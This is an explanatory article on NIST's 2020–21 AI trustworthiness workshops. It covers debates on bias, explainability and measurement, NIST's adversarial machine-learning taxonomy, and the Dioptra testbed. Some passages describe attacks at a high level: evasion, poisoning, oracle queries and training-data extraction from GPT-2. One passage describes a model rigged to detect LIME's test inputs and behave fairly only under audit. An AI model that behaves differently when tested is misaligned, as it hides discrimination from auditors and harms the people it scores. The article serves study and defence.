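# NIST's "Exploring AI Trustworthiness" workshop series, 2020–21

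## The kickoff webinar and its list of characteristics

"Exploring AI Trustworthiness" was a series of public online workshops about what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system worthy of trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, ran the series through its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). It opened with a webinar on 6 August 2020 and continued until mid-2021 with sessions on bias, explainability, measurement and security. NIST hoped that companies, academics and government agencies could agree on the properties a trustworthy system should have, and then on ways to test for them. At the webinar, its director proposed a first list of seven. NIST now calls such properties characteristics, though in 2020 it usually called them "building blocks".

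### Why a measurement agency took up trust in AI

Congress founded NIST in 1901, when measurement in the United States lagged behind that of Britain and Germany and held American industry back (NIST, 2009). NIST is now part of the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot take a faulty AI system off the market or fine the company that sold it.

NIST has influence through standards, which are documents that set common rules or definitions for an industry. In the United States, private bodies write most standards by consensus, and following them is voluntary. Federal agencies contribute experts and may later cite a standard in a purchase contract or a regulation. A test method that begins as NIST advice can therefore become an obligation that another agency enforces. In a January hearing charter, the House Science Committee (2026) still described NIST's main guidance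 on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), as voluntary, although a centre inside NIST now also tests the most advanced AI models.

The workshops grew out of a White House assignment in Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019 and the Federal Register published as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order's main theme was economic and technological leadership, but its five guiding principles also included public trust, alongside civil liberties and privacy, as something the country needed to get the full benefit of AI. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 180 days to issue a plan for federal work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems.

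NIST held a workshop that May, released a draft in July and received comments from more than 40 organisations, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019). It delivered the finished plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August, a day before the deadline. The plan divides the standards AI needs into nine areas, including terminology, data, safety and risk management. NIST found at least some standards already available in every area except trustworthiness, where all were still in development or had yet to be started.

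The plan's second recommendation was for research into how standards could incorporate trustworthiness in practice. (The other three concerned coordination between agencies, partnerships with the private sector and work with other countries.) In its March 2022 progress report, *A Report to Congress*, NIST counted the workshop series, including the kickoff, as work on the second recommendation.

### The webinar of 6 August 2020

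The agenda for NIST's *Exploring AI Trustworthiness* (2020) runs from 1:30 to 4:00 p.m. Eastern time on a Thursday. It begins with a half-hour welcome and keynote by Charles Romine, the director of ITL, and Walter Copan, the director of NIST. A live panel follows at 2:00, a moderated discussion at 2:30, questions from participants at 3:30 and closing remarks at 3:50. According to NIST's AI page that year, Copan sat on the White House's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Romine on a White House subcommittee for machine learning and AI.

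In their announcement, the organisers said they wanted to start a discussion between the private and public sectors about building blocks for trustworthy AI, and about the measurements, methods, standards and tools for putting them into practice. They conceded that there was little agreement on what trustworthy AI is. In his keynote, Copan called the event a possible "AI Woodstock moment" but admitted that, as at Woodstock, the goals were mostly aspirational, with many principles in the field and no clear roadmap (NIST, 2020).

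Five people sat on the panel:

- Lynne Parker, Deputy Chief Technology Officer of the United States, from the White House
- Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University
- Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics
- Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank
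- Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft and also a commissioner of the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that Congress had set up

Horvitz's two posts meant that the panel had members from two large technology companies and two public bodies, but nobody from a regulatory agency.

It is hard to establish what the five said. NIST posted a video of the webinar, but there appears to be no transcript or press report of the discussion. The written record consists of the agenda and the keynote, so the last two hours of the programme survive only on video. Copan did announce that Parker would talk about current thinking on principles for trustworthy AI, the move from principles to practice, and the need for policymakers to understand technical requirements. There is no written record of whether the panel endorsed or disputed the list of characteristics, so it is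 safest to treat the list as Copan's.

### The seven characteristics

Copan presented the seven characteristics as an initial approach, defined each in about a sentence, and asked the audience to help improve the approach. A bank's loan-scoring model can illustrate what the definitions would require. This software reads an application, predicts whether the applicant will repay, and turns the prediction into a score.

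Accuracy is first on the list, and it requires a system to be accurate, effective and fit for its intended purpose. If a lending model gives each of a thousand applicants a 5 percent chance of default, about fifty of them should default. The model must also fit its purpose, because one that predicts car loan repayment very well may be the wrong tool for mortgages.

Copan describes safety as avoiding unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design or use. A loan-scoring model can cause harm without physically injuring anyone. For example, a bank might use a model built to screen small loans to offer much larger ones to people who then cannot repay them. Because Copan's description includes use, the bank shares responsibility for safety with the developer.

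His definition of reliability is close to circular, since it requires systems to reliably do what their makers intended or what people expect. The sensible reading is consistency. The same application should get the same score on Monday and on Friday, and the predictions should remain reasonably accurate when economic conditions change.

Resilience concerns vulnerabilities, attacks and other malicious manipulation. A loan broker might discover that a certain job title raises an applicant's score and coach every client to use it. An intruder might insert false repayment histories into the model's training data. Copan mentioned that NIST had released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems for public comment.

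Copan called the avoidance of bias perhaps the most talked-about item. By his definition, people must design and use AI systems so that errors do not fall disproportionately on certain groups. A lending model would fail this test, however good its overall accuracy, if it wrongly turned away five of every hundred applicants who would have repaid in one group and fifteen of every hundred in another. But the definition covers only errors. If the two groups repaid at different rates, a model could make mistakes equally often in both, approve far more loans in one, and still meet the definition. Others define bias more broadly, and NIST had already scheduled a workshop on the question for 18 August.

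Explainability requires that a system and its outcomes be understandable enough for "mere mortals, the people who use them". The user of a loan model is the bank's loan officer. The applicant has more at stake but does not obviously count as a user. NIST's draft paper on explainable AI, from the same month, is broader. One of its examples of an explanation is telling an applicant why the bank approved or denied the loan (Tiedrich, Choi and Yoon, 2020, *AI Standards Update*).

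The last characteristic was privacy, the protection of individuals' privacy and data. The bank would have to limit what data it collects and who can see it, and make sure nobody can use the model to work out a particular customer's finances.

A bank could not maximise all seven characteristics at once. A scorecard that adds up points for ten facts about the applicant is easy to explain, and the loan officer can check it by hand. A model that combines hundreds of variables may predict defaults better, but leave the officer with no reason to give a refused applicant. FedScoop's *NIST methodically releasing guidance on trustworthy AI* (2020) reports that Elham Tabassi, ITL's chief of staff, named this trade-off between explainability and accuracy at an event that autumn. Privacy can also conflict with avoiding bias. To find out whether errors affect one ethnic group more, the bank has to know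 which applicants belong to it, but a strict privacy policy would bar it from collecting that information. Copan's keynote has no ranking of the seven and no procedure for such cases. Tabassi said users should decide how much trustworthiness and risk they could accept on each requirement. That suits an agency without regulatory powers, but it leaves the decision to the bank and gives the applicant no say.

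The list of characteristics changed over time. The table compares the webinar's version with the one in the 2019 plan and the one Tabassi gave in the autumn, with terms of similar meaning in the same row.

| NIST's plan, August 2019 | Copan, August 2020 | Tabassi, autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Reliability | Reliability | Reliability |
| Explainability | Explainability | Explainability |
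| Resiliency | Resilience | Robustness |
| Objectivity | Avoiding bias | Objectivity |
| Safety | Safety | – |
| Security | – | Security |
| – | Privacy | – |

Some of the differences between the lists are only in wording. Copan's "resilience", for instance, covers much of what the other two lists include under "security". The change in how NIST treated privacy is more substantial. The 2019 plan put privacy in a separate table, with ethics and governance, under non-technical standards that could inform policy, while Copan placed it among the properties that NIST would try to measure. Accountability appears in a longer list elsewhere in the plan but not in the keynote.

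### Measurement, and the risk of moving too early

Copan's argument for such a list started from AI principles. Many already existed, including a set adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States. But two people can agree that AI should be fair and still disagree about whether a given loan model is fair. Copan said that "We'll know it when we see it" could not serve as a definition. Principles become "practically useless" if nobody can even describe their building blocks, so someone has to break each principle into those blocks, define each one in measurable terms, and then supply the tests.

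The 2019 plan includes an example from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose comments NIST reprinted. The law may require a decision process, such as one used in a court, to be transparent. Without a standard for what transparency is and how to measure it, judging objectively whether a system complies can be prohibitively difficult.

NIST could also point to the success of its Text Retrieval Conference, which since 1992 has given research groups a common body of data for comparing their search methods. More than 250 groups have taken part, and according to the plan, the shared data is credited with reviving the field. This is decent evidence that measurement can improve a technology, but weaker evidence about trust, because it is much easier to score whether a search engine finds the right documents than whether an explanation is good enough for its reader.

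Copan's seven definitions were unfinished by his own standard, since he described the work of making the terms measurable as still to come. The keynote gives no thresholds, such as how large a gap in error rates must be to count as disproportionate or how much understanding is sufficient. Copan also remarked, as encouragement, that organisations focus on what they measure, but this focus can also be a drawback. A bank that tracks default predictions and error rates will probably improve them, and may give less thought to anything it doesn't measure. NIST had accepted part of this point in 2019, when it wrote that technical standards cannot address every societal and ethical issue that AI raises.

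Near the end of the speech, Copan warned that standards that arrive too soon can hinder innovation, and that elaborate programmes of conformity assessment (formal checks that a product meets a standard) can waste resources and create "ill-placed user confidence". Misplaced confidence seems the most serious of these dangers. If a certificate for loan models rested on a single test of overall accuracy, a model could pass even if it wrongly refused good borrowers in one group three times as often as in another. The bank could then cite the certificate to anyone who complained, leaving applicants worse off than if no certificate existed. The 2019 plan also supported caution, describing standards for AI safety, risk management, explainability and security as in their formative stages and in need of research. Tabassi repeated the warning in the autumn, saying that NIST understood the urgency but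 wanted to build the scientific foundations first.

NIST had already made much of the case against waiting. According to the plan, standards can also come too late, once established products have so much infrastructure and market power behind them that nobody will adopt anything else. Other standards bodies were already working. An international committee on AI standards had been active since October 2017, with projects on bias, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, and the engineers' association IEEE had begun a series on ethical questions in 2016. NIST warned that standards written without enough American involvement could put US companies at a disadvantage, and Copan had opened his keynote by saying that the work had to go quickly. Users also trust AI systems before standards exist. A bank that buys a scoring model without an agreed test has to rely on what the vendor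 tells it.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because "standards" covers several different things. A shared vocabulary, a public data set or a published test method does little damage if it turns out to be wrong, since researchers can revise it and nobody has to use it. A certificate is much harder to withdraw once people rely on it. Copan's caution is therefore a strong reason to delay certification but a rather weak one to delay the rest. The keynote's only criterion for deciding when the foundations are solid enough is that "the AI community" accepts the building blocks, and Copan did not say who belonged to that community or how anyone would know it had agreed.

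## The workshops on bias and explainability

On 18 August 2020, twelve days after the webinar, NIST held an online workshop on bias, where it asked the AI community to agree on the meaning of one of Copan's seven characteristics. It held another online workshop, on explainability, from 26 to 28 January 2021. Each workshop contributed to a published report. NIST also released both reports as drafts and collected comments on them, so the workshops have a much fuller written record than the webinar.

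### The bias workshop

Elham Tabassi, who opened and closed the workshop, told Federal News Network beforehand that people often use the same term, such as "bias", to mean different things. NIST had asked all registrants to define bias in AI. According to NIST's *Pre-workshop brief* (2020), they broadly agreed on why bias matters but were less consistent on what it is or how to measure it. Many worried that models would echo or amplify society's racial and gender biases. Many also stressed the quality of training data, often with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

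Those two worries call for different remedies. If a bank's lending records are full of mistakes, correcting them should improve a model that learns from them. But if the records accurately show that the bank used to turn away good borrowers from certain neighbourhoods, cleaner data only teaches the model to repeat that pattern more precisely.

To prepare, NIST staff had reviewed 243 publications on bias in AI. More than half (129) were journal articles, and most of the rest were conference papers, reports and news or web pages. The staff also searched an academic database for work on AI bias or fairness and counted the subject labels on the 1,000 documents it returned. Computer science appeared 357 times, medicine 116 times and sociology 43 times. These labels are a rough guide, but they suggest that sociologists had a small part in the debate, even though it was partly about society.

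There was also no agreed way to describe where bias might enter, because the AI life cycle had no standard version. The life-cycle models in use had from three to eight phases. The two most cited came from the General Services Administration, a US government agency, and the OECD, while the international committee on AI standards was still drafting another. All the models began with planning and the choice of a problem, before anyone wrote an algorithm, and all included validation. But they put validation at different points and used "development" for different activities. An instruction to check for bias "at validation" could therefore mean before release for one bank and after release for another.

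The agenda in NIST's *Bias in AI Workshop* (2020) has two panels. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution moderated the morning panel, on bias in data. The panellists were Andrew Burt, a lawyer at bnh.ai, which specialises in AI; Alexandra Chouldechova, who studies algorithmic fairness at Carnegie Mellon University; Fernando Diaz, formerly of Microsoft Research Montréal; and Teresa Tung of Accenture Labs. They were to discuss whether developers can remove society's biases from data that reflects society, and how to avoid adding more.

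Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School moderated the afternoon panel, titled "Algorithmic bias is in the question, not the answer". The speakers were Aylin Caliskan of George Washington University, Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, Kush Varshney of IBM, and Nicol Turner Lee, who had also been on the webinar panel. The title presumably refers to how developers frame a problem. For example, a bank that asks a model which applicants will be most profitable, rather than which will repay, may favour people who run up late fees. One of the prepared questions was whether "debiasing" is a suspect approach.

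After each panel the participants split into five groups, each with a facilitator and a scribe. All five had the same questions, such as what the "right data" would be and whether algorithms can reduce the bias in data. The groups met for 45 minutes, and the facilitators then reported back to everyone.

It is difficult to tell what the discussions contributed. Tabassi told FedScoop that autumn that she hoped to publish results by the end of the year, or early February at the latest. The draft report that drew on the workshop appeared in June 2021. Its appendix has one paragraph on the event, which records that participants valued such forums and saw bias as a long-term problem. According to the draft, its text includes the main takeaways from the workshop, but they are not marked. The draft also drew on a review of 313 publications, so the participants' ideas can't be separated from those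 in the literature.

### The draft on bias and its critics

The draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), did not settle on a single definition of bias either. It quoted the statistical definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth", and also presented the legal ideas of differential treatment and disparate impact, which correspond to direct and indirect discrimination. Its glossary listed 37 kinds of bias.

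Their main proposal was to manage bias by stage of the life cycle. They reduced the competing life-cycle models to three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. They argued that working through one industry or use at a time would not scale because it is hard to predict where people will use a system.

The paper's example of a failure in design and development was GRADE, an algorithm that a university used to assess PhD applicants. Its developers had no direct measure of a "good fit", and a university can't know how good a student is until after enrolment. The developers used past admission decisions instead, so the model learned to imitate earlier admissions officers. For deployment, the paper cited ride-hailing apps whose algorithms had learned to charge more for trips to and from low-income, non-white neighbourhoods.

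Schwartz and colleagues aimed to reduce bias and did not expect to eliminate it. But they wrote that developers should reject fraudulent or pseudoscientific tools outright rather than try to make them bias-free.

NIST extended the deadline for comments from 5 August to 10 September (NIST, 2021). A letter from 20 civil rights and community groups was among the harshest comments NIST published. Its signatories included the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Legal Aid Society of New York City. Neither panel at the workshop had included a speaker from a civil rights organisation.

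The groups called a focus on fixing the algorithm "dangerously idealistic." They wrote that police officers in many cities routinely edit photographs before running a facial recognition search, which adds bias that no review of the software would find. Crime data is harder to correct because it partly records where the police choose to patrol. A developer can correct a skewed sample by finding a more balanced one, but the groups argued that no unbiased data set on American policing exists. They also accused NIST of failing to ask whether anyone should build such technology.

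That last accusation was not quite fair, since the draft did advise rejecting some systems, and the groups themselves later asked for more emphasis on stopping harmful projects early. Their argument about police data is much stronger. A three-stage process helps developers take more care in finding suitable data, but that is little use when they can't find any.

Several other commenters wanted a broader account of bias. The American Civil Liberties Union criticized the missing legal context, the market incentives that reward untrustworthy AI, and the exclusion of affected communities from decisions about these systems. The Georgetown Center on Privacy & Technology welcomed the attention to pre-design and social context but also raised concerns. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected to the glossary's description of societal bias as a byproduct of human cognition,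 writing that sexism is a product of hierarchical social systems.

Kathy Rondon, who works in data governance, pointed out that the ISO definition of bias as deviation from the truth fails when the truth itself is discriminatory. If employers in a town underpay women, and women there default on loans slightly more often as a result, a model that gives women lower scores does not deviate from the truth and so has no bias under that definition.

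The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance, which represents equipment manufacturers, said the draft wrongly implied that AI products in every sector reach the market without oversight, when the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed hundreds of medical ones. It wanted different approaches for different sectors. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, feared that policymakers would mistake a preliminary document for a definitive guide. It also pointed out that some tests for bias require data on protected characteristics, which developers often do not have. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, whose members study drug effects in large populations, struggled to find any constructive advice on how to identify and manage bias.

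### The final text on bias

NIST published the final version, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2022, with Burt, the morning panellist, among its authors. It still includes the ISO definition, but now adds that a statistical perspective does not capture all the risks of bias in AI. It also has a new section on legal context, added, according to the document, in response to public comments. It sorts bias into three categories: systemic, statistical and computational, and human.

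Systemic bias results from institutions operating in ways that disadvantage certain groups, whether or not anyone intends it. A bank that never opened branches in poor districts, for example, will have few records of borrowers there. Statistical and computational bias arises in the data and the algorithm. A model trained on that bank's records may predict defaults badly for people from those districts. Human bias includes the way people fill in missing information. A loan officer who assumes that the district's residents are risky may accept a low score without question and doubt a high one. In its announcement, NIST called the combination of the three "a pernicious mixture" and argued for a "socio-technical" approach, which considers the society around an AI system as well as the software.

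The final text addressed much of the criticism from civil rights groups and sociologists. Two of its three categories of bias now concern people and institutions, and FedScoop reported praise for its advice to consult historically marginalised groups and specialists from outside computing. The text did less to meet requests for practical instructions. It gives preliminary guidance on data sets, testing and human factors, but NIST described it as only "a first step on the roadmap" towards detailed guidance.

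The 20 groups' largest demand was that developers stop work on harmful AI systems, many of which the groups believed would do intolerable damage "in any hands". NIST could not meet this demand because it has no regulatory powers.

### The explainability workshop

The explainability workshop started from a draft NIST had published in August 2020, which set out four principles that an explainable AI system should follow. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reported that Jonathon Phillips, a co-author of the draft, said an explanation that satisfied an engineer might not work for someone with a different background. He therefore wanted a wide range of people to help refine the draft.

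In its comment on the draft, the Center for Data Innovation (2020) questioned whether explanations build trust. It cited an experiment in which 327 people judged systems for detecting offensive tweets. Participants generally trusted the more accurate systems more, but the effect of the explanations was less straightforward. A bank that wants applicants to trust its loan model might do better to improve the predictions first.

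For the workshop itself, NIST counted 920 registrations and 563 attendees over the three days. The first day had three panels of 90 minutes each:

- **Explanations in the AI life cycle:** Umeshwar Dayal of Hitachi America, Michael Hind of IBM and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI
- **Explainability and trustworthy AI:** Will Carter of Google, Sumeet Chabria of Bank of America and Frank Torres of Microsoft
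- **Risk management:** Patrick Hall of bnh.ai and George Washington University, Nahla Ivy, NIST's own enterprise risk officer, and Courtney Lang of ITI

The next two days had 42 discussion rooms in nine one-hour slots. Each panel topic came up in three slots, at different times of day to suit different time zones. Five facilitators then summarised the common themes in a closing session.

NIST's summary includes a disclaimer that it documents outside views and does not represent official positions. It rarely identifies who held a view or how many people did.

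Panellists agreed that explanations are necessary at every stage of the life cycle. Many people in the discussion rooms thought so too, although they disagreed about where its beginning, middle and end lay. This agreement is weak evidence that explanations are necessary throughout, because people who sign up for a workshop on explainability probably value explanations already.

Participants also stressed that an explanation has to fit its audience, and panellists said it was necessary to know "who is explaining what to whom". A developer may need to trace an error in a loan model, a manager may need to know when to overrule the model, and an applicant needs to know why the bank refused the loan. Five of the nine panellists worked for large companies and none for a consumer organisation, so no panellist directly represented applicants.

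The remaining finding was that explanations carry risks of their own. Participants mentioned threats to privacy and security, and the danger of giving an audience too much or too little detail. Some thought organisations could adapt existing risk management frameworks to AI, while others wanted more specific methods.

### The four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the final report, followed in September. Its authors credit the workshop and the public comments with informing the four principles: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits. For example, a bank's model that refuses a loan and gives the reason "debts too high for income" meets the explanation principle, which requires a system to supply reasons for its outputs.

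**Explanation** requires only that the system deliver or contain some evidence or reason for its outputs or processes. The bank's message meets this principle, and would even if it were false or nobody could understand it, because the principle sets no standard of quality.

The **Meaningful** principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation. Most applicants would understand the message about debt. A table of 300 numerical weights might suit the developer, but the applicant would not understand it.

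**Explanation accuracy** requires an explanation to reflect the real reason for the output or the system's real process. If the model based its output on the applicant's postcode, the message about debt fails this requirement, however plausible it sounds. Explanation accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decision, so the bank could be right to refuse the loan and still give a false reason.

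**Knowledge limits** requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when confidence in its output is high enough. A model built for personal loans should not score a restaurant chain, or an applicant whose file is too thin to support a prediction. Phillips and colleagues illustrate both cases with a bird-identification system, which should not name a species for a picture of an apple or a badly blurred bird.

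The principles can conflict. A short reason is easy to understand but leaves out much of what the model did, while a complete account may be useless to the applicant. The paper acknowledges this and says the right balance depends on the context. It also reports that the trade-off Tabassi had described between explainability and accuracy is disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases a model people can read directly is just as accurate as an opaque one. She wants developers to avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate.

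The final version kept all four principles from the draft but changed their wording. According to Nextgov, the draft called for evidence or reasons for all of a system's outputs. The final version calls for reasons for "outputs and/or processes", and processes include documentation of the system's design and data. This is broader but easier to satisfy. A bank could arguably meet the first principle by documenting how it built the model, without ever explaining an individual refusal.

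The final report's abstract still refers to explanations that "individual users" can understand, apparently left over from the draft, but the principle now refers to "intended consumer(s)". The new wording can include a loan applicant, whom Copan's definition did not clearly cover, but only if the bank intends the explanation for applicants.

The final report also has a new section on the risks of explanations, the subject of the workshop's third panel. The workshop probably influenced this section, though the report does not trace it to any particular discussion. One risk is that explanations expose trade secrets. An explanation of a single loan refusal reveals little about the lender's model, but someone who collected hundreds of them could begin to work out its rules.

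"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" offers its principles as a guide to future measurement, and the methods for measuring them were at very different stages. Researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of a system's decisions but were still developing them for the accuracy of its explanations. One approach is to change an input that the explanation lists as important and see whether the output changes. If the applicant's debts fall sharply and the score barely moves, debt was probably not the reason. To test whether an explanation is meaningful, researchers can ask people to predict what the system will do. In one such study, on house prices, people sometimes predicted a less transparent model's output more accurately, perhaps because the more transparent model gave them too much information. The paper reports little work on evaluating knowledge limits.

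People are not a good benchmark either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and found the explanations largely unreliable. For example, a loan officer may sincerely give a reason for refusing a loan but be wrong about what prompted the decision.

Explanations can also hide bias. LIME, a common tool, explains a decision by feeding the system slightly altered versions of the same case and measuring how the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe research showing that a developer can exploit this method, because the altered cases differ from real ones in ways a system can learn to detect. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but makes fair decisions whenever it detects an altered case. The explanations would then look harmless, and an auditor who relied on them would miss the discrimination.

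## Security and measurement in the 2021 sessions

A lender that rigs its model to fool LIME is attacking a testing tool. Researchers call the study of such attacks, and of defences against them, adversarial machine learning. NIST does not appear to have held a workshop on security in the series, although Copan's definition of resilience covered attacks on AI systems. Speakers instead discussed security at two broader workshops in 2021, one in March on the characteristics of trustworthy AI and one in June on measurement. NIST staff also worked on attacks and defences outside the series.

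### The missing security workshop

When NIST announced the series, it gave a date only for the bias workshop and promised others on further technical requirements. In December 2020, NIST's *artificial intelligence* page listed the explainability workshop among its events, but no security event. NIST's page on AI security, *AI Research*, describes later workshops, including one on data centres in July 2026, but none from 2020 or 2021.

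The closest match to a security workshop is an online meeting on 19 November 2020. The AI Assurance Workshop (2020) lists two contacts for it, one of them at NIST. Participants were to discuss how to test an AI system's performance, including its safety and security, and the topics included adversarial AI. But the group's leadership team was meeting to plan a larger event for the following spring, and the organisers did not present the meeting as part of NIST's series. NIST could have held a security workshop that has no page today, though this seems unlikely because it has kept its pages for the webinar and for the workshops on bias and measurement.

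### A taxonomy of attacks

NIST was working on security before the series began. In October 2019 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a draft report, NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The NCCoE wanted a common language for attacks and defences that later standards could use. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* lists evasion, poisoning and oracle as the draft's three main categories of attack. The broker who coaches clients on job titles is attempting evasion, and the intruder with the false repayment histories is poisoning the training data. In an oracle attack, someone might submit hundreds of invented applications and use the scores to work out the model's rules.

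Comments on the draft were due by 16 December 2019, so Copan's remark in August 2020 that it was out for comment seems to have been out of date. A year after the deadline, the NCCoE was still reviewing the comments.

Three researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, responded with *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They argued that the draft followed the academic literature, which concentrates on the properties of different algorithms and neglects the varied goals of attackers. Their example was a model that counts the people in a video frame and sometimes misses people in winter hats. If the model monitors a secure door, an intruder in a hat can slip in behind someone with a badge. If a pharmacy uses it to count customers in a queue, the hat only spoils the count, even if somebody designed the hat to fool the camera. The pharmacy should worry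 more about an attacker who switches on the model's logging feature and collects pictures of customers. Whether an action breaches security therefore depends on the owner's decision about what to protect, which security specialists call a security policy.

The SEI researchers also wanted NIST to look at systems in operation. A bank, for example, might check its loan model every month against a fixed set of past cases. An attacker who tampered with those cases could make a working model look faulty, causing the bank to waste money on retraining, or make a failing model look sound. The draft had a label for only the first of these attacks. Its definitions also focused heavily on classification (sorting inputs into categories), although attackers can target other kinds of machine learning.

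NIST replaced the draft NISTIR 8269 with a new draft (NIST, 2023), then published the first final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), in January 2024. That edition grouped attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), keeps this grouping and has an index of attacks. It covers predictive systems, such as loan models, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. An attacker on a predictive system may want to disrupt the service (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract restricted information (privacy). For generative systems, the 2025 edition adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

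This edition meets much of SEI's criticism, but not all of it. It covers poisoning attacks on systems that learn without labelled examples, and its definition of ensemble learning, which combines several models, is no longer limited to classification, as SEI had requested. But Vassilev and colleagues define an attacker's goals as the properties of the system that the attacker wants to violate, whereas SEI meant the attacker's underlying purposes, such as making money or spying. The 2025 taxonomy would class a hat designed to fool the people counter as an evasion attack on the system's integrity both at the secure door and in the pharmacy, although only the door's owner has a security problem. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, and they still take their terms from the research literature. This is defensible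 in a reference work, since NIST cannot know what each owner wants to protect, but a bank would have to add its own security policy before it could use the taxonomy to decide which attacks matter most.

### Dioptra, a testbed for attacks and defences

A taxonomy names attacks but cannot show whether a defence works. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in some modern cryptography. Developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and a new kind of attack may defeat them, so testing has to continue.

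In his keynote, Copan said that NIST was working to launch a testbed for AI vulnerabilities. NIST offered the testbed, free software called Dioptra, as a pre-release in connection with the June 2021 workshop. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap the data set, model, attack or defence. For example, a bank could poison the training data of a loan model, measure the drop in accuracy, then add a defence and repeat the test with everything else unchanged.

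Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, presented Dioptra to a federal advisory board in 2022. He told the board that many measurements were available and that users needed to understand how they applied to their own systems, Nextgov reported. NIST also asks users to consider whether their product needs AI. Security had come first, but by April 2023 the NCCoE was presenting Dioptra as a foundation for measuring other characteristics too. In August 2026, NIST still described the platform as under development.

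### The National Academies workshop

On 3 and 4 March 2021 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, held a NIST-sponsored workshop. Its planning committee had to clarify what trustworthiness means without starting from a fixed definition. The proceedings, *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), cover a keynote by Eric Horvitz and five panels. They attribute most views to specific people, which makes them more useful than NIST's summary of the explainability workshop, but they carry a disclaimer that the statements are those of individual participants.

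The first panel covered finance, health and transport. Unlike the webinar panel, it included regulators, from the Federal Reserve Board and the Food and Drug Administration. David Palmer of the Federal Reserve thought prescriptive guidance on AI would be difficult to write and probably less useful than general principles, because the technology changes so fast. Like Cynthia Rudin, Agus Sudjianto of Wells Fargo wanted lenders to make critical decisions, such as credit approval, with models that people can interpret directly, rather than rely on explanations added afterwards.

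On the second panel, about robustness, explainability and generalisation, Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described a flaw in models that identify serious skin lesions. Developers typically train them on pictures of patients who have already had surgery, and the models learn to rely heavily on the surgical scars. They then perform worse on patients with serious lesions who have not yet had surgery, the group that most needs a diagnosis. Testing on more pictures from the same source would not reveal the problem, because those patients have scars too. Copan's definition of accuracy required fitness for purpose, and this example shows why a high test score is not enough to establish it.

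Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that an image recognition model can succeed at its task without learning the intended concept. He doubted that technical specifications could fully capture trustworthiness. He said that patients trust doctors partly because there is a system for reporting errors and malpractice, and that AI could have a similar one.

In reply to a question about trade-offs between explainability, security and privacy, Madry said that keeping a system secret for security is counterproductive, because opaque systems are hard to diagnose and an open one can attract a community with an interest in its security. His argument about finding faults is good, but openness also helps attackers. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to a model's parameters, code or training data can be crucial for stronger attacks. If a bank published its loan model,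 independent researchers might find the flaw in the way it treats job titles, but the broker might find it too. Openness would improve security only if the bank could fix such flaws before many people exploited them.

The third panel covered fairness, privacy and contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a result. Ilya Mironov of Facebook described an attack that extracted names and addresses from the training data of GPT-2, an early text generator. Much of the private data it recovered had appeared there only once. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania explained that mathematical measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. A bank can equalise rejection rates across racial groups, for instance, and still treat an individual applicant unfairly.

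Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust arises in the setting where people use a system and is not a property of the technology itself. His example was software that marks school essays. He argued that trust matters most when a student disputes a mark, though the software's makers usually discuss it in terms of accuracy and reliability. A dispute raises the question of whether the whole arrangement is fair, including the teacher and the school board. Hirsch therefore wanted designers to plan for disputes by telling people that an algorithm is involved, explaining the particular result and giving them a right of appeal.

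This seriously challenges Copan's approach, because no test of a loan model can show whether the bank will listen to a refused applicant. But testing is still useful. Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, on the measurement panel, proposed separating people's subjective trust from the engineering question of whether a system behaves as its makers intended and under what conditions it fails. A bank could use tests to answer Saria's question and still need Hirsch's appeals process for the cases its model gets wrong.

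Nico Economou of the company H5 told the same panel about software that finds relevant documents for lawsuits. Its operators typically believed it was more accurate than NIST had found in tests at the Text Retrieval Conference, a programme that the 2019 plan had presented as a success. He warned that good measurements had not been enough to give them a realistic view of their tools.

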